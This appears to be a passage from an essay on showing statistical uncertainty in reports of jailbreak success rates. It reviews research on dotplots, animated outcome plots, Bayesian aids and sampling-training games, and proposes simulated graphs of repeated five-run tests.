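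Many charts of jailbreak rates show error bars on top of solid columns. Readers of these charts tend to consider values inside the column more likely than values just above it. Plotting each rate as a single dot avoids this.

### Counting dots and watching draws

A quantile dotplot replaces the bar with a fixed number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. *VizTA* (2025) groups quantile dotplots with icon arrays, which also use separate marks that people can count. Suppose a reader initially considers all true rates equally likely, then learns that an attack succeeded in 4 of 5 trials. In a plot of 20 dots, 2 would lie below a true rate of 50%, and 10 would lie between 70% and 90%. To estimate the chance that the attack works less than half the time, the reader counts the dots below 50% and divides by 20. If the attack had instead succeeded in 400 of 500 trials, all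 20 dots would lie between 76% and 84%.

Hofman and colleagues cite several experiments in which displays of this general kind helped people estimate probabilities or make better decisions. In one, quantile dotplots improved decisions about public transit, but deciding when to leave for a bus is a different task from deciding how far to trust a small sample.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result, drawn at random. Viewers estimate a probability from how often something happens across the frames. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested these plots with 288 paid online workers. The workers were shown measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater and estimated, for example, how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. A third saw an animation that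 showed a new vial every 0.4 seconds, a third saw error bars that covered 95% of the vials, and the rest saw violin plots, shapes that are widest where values are most common.

The table shows how far the average answer was from the correct one, in percentage points.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is B above A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
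| The same, other values | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| The same, little variation between vials | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| The same, A and B rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| How often is B above both A and C? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

For questions about a single chemical, the three displays usually worked about equally well. The animation was worse for estimating a chemical's average level when that level varied widely, probably because viewers had to combine many scattered positions in their heads.

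The fourth row applies to comparisons of two models on the same prompts. Separate error bars for the models cannot show that the same prompts tend to break both, just as separate bars for A and B cannot show that the two levels rise and fall together. An animation with one prompt per frame, showing its outcome on each model, would preserve this information.

Animations add sampling error of their own because viewers see a limited number of frames. Viewers in the experiment typically watched about 90 frames, or 36 seconds. Hullman and colleagues calculate that if the correct answer is 66%, someone who counts perfectly over 25 frames would be within 19 percentage points of it 95% of the time. Over 100 frames, the margin falls to 9 points.

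The experiment did not test whether animation helps people use sample size. Each frame showed a single vial, and participants judged how much vials differ, not how precisely the scientists had measured the average. Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the study with draws that each represent a whole sample, but say it is unclear whether a lay audience could understand them.

### A precise average and a wide spread

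Two later studies examined what happens when readers mistake the precision of an average for the consistency of individual outcomes. Hofman and colleagues asked online participants to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 meters on average, versus 100 meters for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

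Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. These extended about one meter to either side of the average. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides and extended about 30 meters. On average, the first group thought that the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it, while the second group thought it would win 67% of the time and offered 50. A participant who wanted the highest expected winnings would have paid at most 17.50. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the gap between the offers narrowed from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars.

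A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, added an animation of individual slides and a graph of the confidence intervals on a wider axis. For the same small advantage, participants offered 88 Ice Dollars when they saw ordinary confidence intervals, 70 when they saw the wider axis, 52 when they saw prediction intervals and 49 when they saw the animation. Unlike in the seawater study, the animation was not clearly better than the prediction intervals, which are static bars showing the spread of outcomes. Hofman and colleagues suspect that their first question made the task easier. Participants had just said that two standard boulders would each win half the time, so they could see that the special boulder must win more often.

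These participants were not scientists, but in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), Zhang, Heck and colleagues conclude from three further randomized experiments that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. Showing only how precisely researchers know an average can therefore make a finding look more important than it is.

This confusion is unlikely with a single jailbreak rate, because each attempt either succeeds or fails and cannot be 80% successful. The rate also determines the spread, as with any yes-or-no outcome.

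Readers can make a similar mistake when comparing models. Suppose 400 of 500 attacks succeed against one model and 350 of 500 against another, giving 95% intervals of 76% to 83% and 66% to 74%. If the outcomes on the two models are independent, an attack has the same outcome on both 62% of the time, succeeds against only the first 24% of the time, and succeeds against only the second 14% of the time. But a reader who sees the intervals drawn as two short, clearly separated bars may think that switching to the second model would stop most attacks.

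The original confusion can also return when researchers average over prompts or harm scores. An average success rate of 50% may come from prompts that each work half the time, or from a set where half always work and the rest never do. Either set can produce a narrow interval around the average.

Prediction intervals and animations of single outcomes did best in the boulder experiments, but they would be a poor choice for showing that a jailbreak study was small, because the spread they show does not shrink as the sample grows. Each frame or dot has to represent a whole repeated study, such as five attempts, instead of one attempt to show how precise a jailbreak rate is.

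### Showing readers how far to change their minds

In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019), Kim, Walls and colleagues compared people's changes of opinion with those Bayes' rule prescribes. On average, people roughly followed the rule with small samples but departed from it with large ones. This agrees with Benjamin's finding that people underrate large samples more than small ones.

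*Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) tested two aids against common formats, such as an estimate with the sample size beside it or a shaded interval, in an experiment with 4,800 people. One aid was a graph of the "posterior", the opinion a person should reach by combining their earlier view with the new data. The other was an analogy that conveyed how uncertain the data were. When the data came from a sample of 158, both aids brought the average change of opinion closer to the correct one. Asking people for their earlier view could also help by itself.

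For a jailbreak, a reader using such a program might first enter the success rate they expect. Suppose the reader expects 30% and is as sure of it as someone who has seen 3 successes in 10 trials. After 4 successes in 5 new trials, the combined estimate is 7 in 15, or 47%. After 400 in 500, it is 403 in 510, or 79%. The graph would show a much larger change for the larger study, so the reader would not have to work out how much weight each result deserves. An online article could draw a graph from each reader's estimate, which a printed newspaper could not do.

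### A game that taught people to wait

Graphs can help someone read one report, but training might also help with every later one. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) tested whether people can learn the effect of sample size by watching samples grow. The participants were 100 adults who had studied life or social sciences at university for at least one term.

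In each of the game's 80 rounds, participants saw a cloud of pink dots for a control group and a cloud of blue dots for a treated group. In half the rounds, both clouds came from the same population. In the other half, the treatment raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations on average, which for men's heights would be about 3 centimeters. Each round began with 10 dots per group, and the number doubled every two seconds up to 320. Participants could wait for more data or decide at any point whether the treatment worked.

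Participants gained 4 points for a correct answer and lost 4 for a wrong one. They earned 2 more points if they answered correctly at the smallest sample that made one explanation 40 times as likely as the other. The effect was so small that they needed at least 80 dots per group for a reasonable chance of detecting it. After each answer, they saw the full sample, whether they were right, and the distributions the dots came from. They received a cash bonus based on their points.

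Participants also took a 12-question quiz before the game and a parallel version afterwards, with a small payment for each correct answer. Six questions covered basic probability and six covered the effect of sample size. One of the sample-size questions resembled the hospital problem, and another asked how the length of a squash match affects the better player's chance of winning. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would average 1.5 correct answers out of six.

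Earnings clearly rose between the first and last 20 rounds. About 38% of participants said they had learned to wait for larger samples, and they earned more than the others in the last 20 rounds. The rest seemed to rely on the visible distance between the two averages, which is a poor guide in small samples.

But the quiz scores did not improve. Before the game, 20% of participants got none of the sample-size questions right, and only two people got more than four right. Without those two, the average score was about 1.8 out of six before the game and 1.7 afterwards. People who had improved more at the game did not improve more on the quiz. Even in the group that had learned to wait, the average fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

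The study could have missed a small benefit. According to its calculations, if a third of the participants had learned to answer one more question, the main analysis would have detected the improvement only about half the time. The results are still hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

Some wrong answers suggest that participants knew a rule about sample size but did not know when to apply it. Two questions differed only in the number of animals tested for poisoning. With 10 animals, the most common answer was that the researchers needed more data, which was correct. With 160, the most common answer was to test another 100, even though the evidence for poisoning was already overwhelming. Someone who read jailbreak rates with the same habit would ask for more trials whether a study reported 4 successes in 5 or 400 in 500.

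### Why the lesson did not carry over

Players could earn more by learning to wait, without learning how much averages vary or why. The quiz questions about sample size required some understanding of that variation, and several resembled the questions about many samples that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found especially hard. A safety researcher could learn to run more attacks before publishing and still expect another team's five-trial result to replicate.

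The session took about an hour, and nobody explained how the game related to the quiz. Bishop and colleagues argue that students need explicit instruction in several contexts as well as simulated data. They suggest asking students to answer a question and then simulate that exact problem. They also cite a tutorial by Aberson and others that did improve students' understanding of how averages behave. It combined simulated samples with a detailed explanation of the standard error.

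Longer practice may not be enough either. In a study by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, whose height questions appear earlier, people also received prolonged interactive training. They came to understand the effects of sample size better, but were no better at answering questions about how much averages vary. Many thought these questions were about the variation within one sample. Bishop and colleagues suggest that students learn early that a larger sample doesn't change the expected average or the spread of individual values, and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't change the spread of averages either.

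Gok and Goldstone found similar limits in 33 classroom studies of sampling simulations. The simulations seemed to encourage general habits, such as talking about chance and avoiding claims of certainty. But many students did not realize that averages vary less in larger samples, even after watching this happen. Some children decided that large samples were worse because none matched the population perfectly. Others confused a graph of many averages with a graph of one sample, partly because both were histograms. None of the studies was a controlled experiment, so even the benefits are tentative.

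Training has been more successful where the test was easier or people could use simulations while answering. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge reported in 2021 that people judged small samples better after direct instruction, playing a training game, or watching someone else play it. According to Bishop and colleagues, one test question describes a girl who scores two goals in her first soccer game and whose father predicts that she will be the team's top scorer. Participants rate their confidence in the prediction on a seven-point scale. Someone who had only become more suspicious of all predictions could improve on such a question. The question does not measure whether people trust 500 observations more than 5, or by how much.

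Sedlmeier had people draw samples from an urn, which makes the role of chance obvious. Gok and Goldstone list this among the successful ways of reducing errors in sampling problems. The result shows that people can reason better when a problem looks like a game of chance, but a news article about a jailbreak usually doesn't.

Morey and Hoekstra gave scientists a way to see what chance alone would produce. The scientists had to decide which of two groups of elves made more toys. They did not see the sample size, but they could view as many randomly shuffled results as they liked, which they knew contained no real difference. When there was no difference, 86% of 136 participants said so. When the difference was 0.3 standard deviations, about 80% answered correctly. The shuffled results already reflected the sample size, so the scientists could reach the right conclusion without thinking about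 sample size.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, studied this kind of simulated experience more generally, asking when people judge probabilities more accurately from experience than from a description. Many people do not understand descriptions such as confidence intervals, and a reader could instead watch simulated tests one after another.

Seeing cases one at a time can also make judgments less accurate. In the headache experiment by Barreiro and colleagues, participants who saw the 32 patients one after another rated the useless substance's effectiveness at 59 out of 100 on average, well above the ratings from participants who saw a table of icons or a frequency tree. The first group saw data from one study rather than simulated repeats, but they too had to keep a running count in their heads.

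### Ranking the formats

The posterior graph and the uncertainty analogy have the best evidence for helping people as they read, because the 2020 experiment compared people's changes of opinion with the changes the data justified. Simulated chance results have the next best evidence. The scientists in Morey and Hoekstra's experiment used them well, but the experiment hid the sample size, so it tested the scientists' use of sample size only indirectly.

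Animated draws rank third. They greatly improved some probability estimates in the seawater study but were no better than prediction intervals in the boulder study, and neither study tested whether readers took sample size into account. The evidence for quantile dotplots comes from tasks even less like judging jailbreak rates. Ordinary error bars rank last because even researchers often misread them, although a correctly drawn confidence interval contains the necessary information.

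The evidence for lasting learning is weaker. Yoon and colleagues' training made people more careful about small samples in general. Combining simulation with explicit instruction looks more promising than simulation alone, but Bishop and colleagues' game had no detectable effect on new problems.

### Simulating a five-run test

A report on four successful jailbreaks in five runs could show readers how often a weaker attack would do at least as well. To simulate an attack that works half the time, a program draws five random outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success, and counts the successes. It repeats this many times. In the long run, four or more successes appear in 19% of the simulated tests. The table gives the expected results of 100 such tests for this attack and two others.

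| True rate | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 36 | 31 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 16 | 31 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 41 | 33 |

Four successes in five attempts would be unusual for an attack that works 30% of the time, but not for one that works 50% or 80%. Readers can see this from the "4 of 5" column without knowing what a confidence interval is.

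For print, a still graph would be more reliable than an animation. If a reader watched only ten simulated tests of the 50% attack, there would be a 13% chance that none of them had four or more successes. The graph could instead show 32 dots, one for each equally likely sequence of five outcomes. The dots would be stacked above the six possible results, from zero to five successes, in columns of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. The six dots for four or five successes would be darker, and an arrow would mark the real result. The caption could read: "Each dot is an imaginary test of an attack that works half the time. Six of the 32 tests have at least as many successes as the real one."

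A second row could show 32 imaginary tests of the same attack with 500 runs each. On an axis from 0% to 100%, all the dots would lie between 45% and 55%, far from the observed 80%. Readers could then see why 400 successes in 500 runs rule out an attack that works half the time, while 4 in 5 do not. The labels should identify the dots as imaginary, because students in Gok and Goldstone's review often confused simulated samples with real ones.

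If a study found 0 successes in 20 attempts, simulating repeat tests at the observed rate will produce 0 successes every time, and the graph will wrongly show no uncertainty. The writer should instead simulate a plausible higher rate. For instance, an attack that works 10% of the time would fail all 20 times in about 12 of 100 simulated tests. The simulation should also copy the design of the real study, as Hullman and colleagues advise. If the researchers made ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios, treating all 720 as independent would make the repeats look too similar.

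Researchers could test the graph by showing it to half the readers of a five-run report and half the readers of a 500-run report. All the readers would estimate how much a repeat study's result might differ. If the graph helped, it would make readers of the five-run report expect larger differences and readers of the 500-run report expect smaller ones. A month later, the same readers could judge a new report without a graph, which would show whether they had learned anything they could use on their own.
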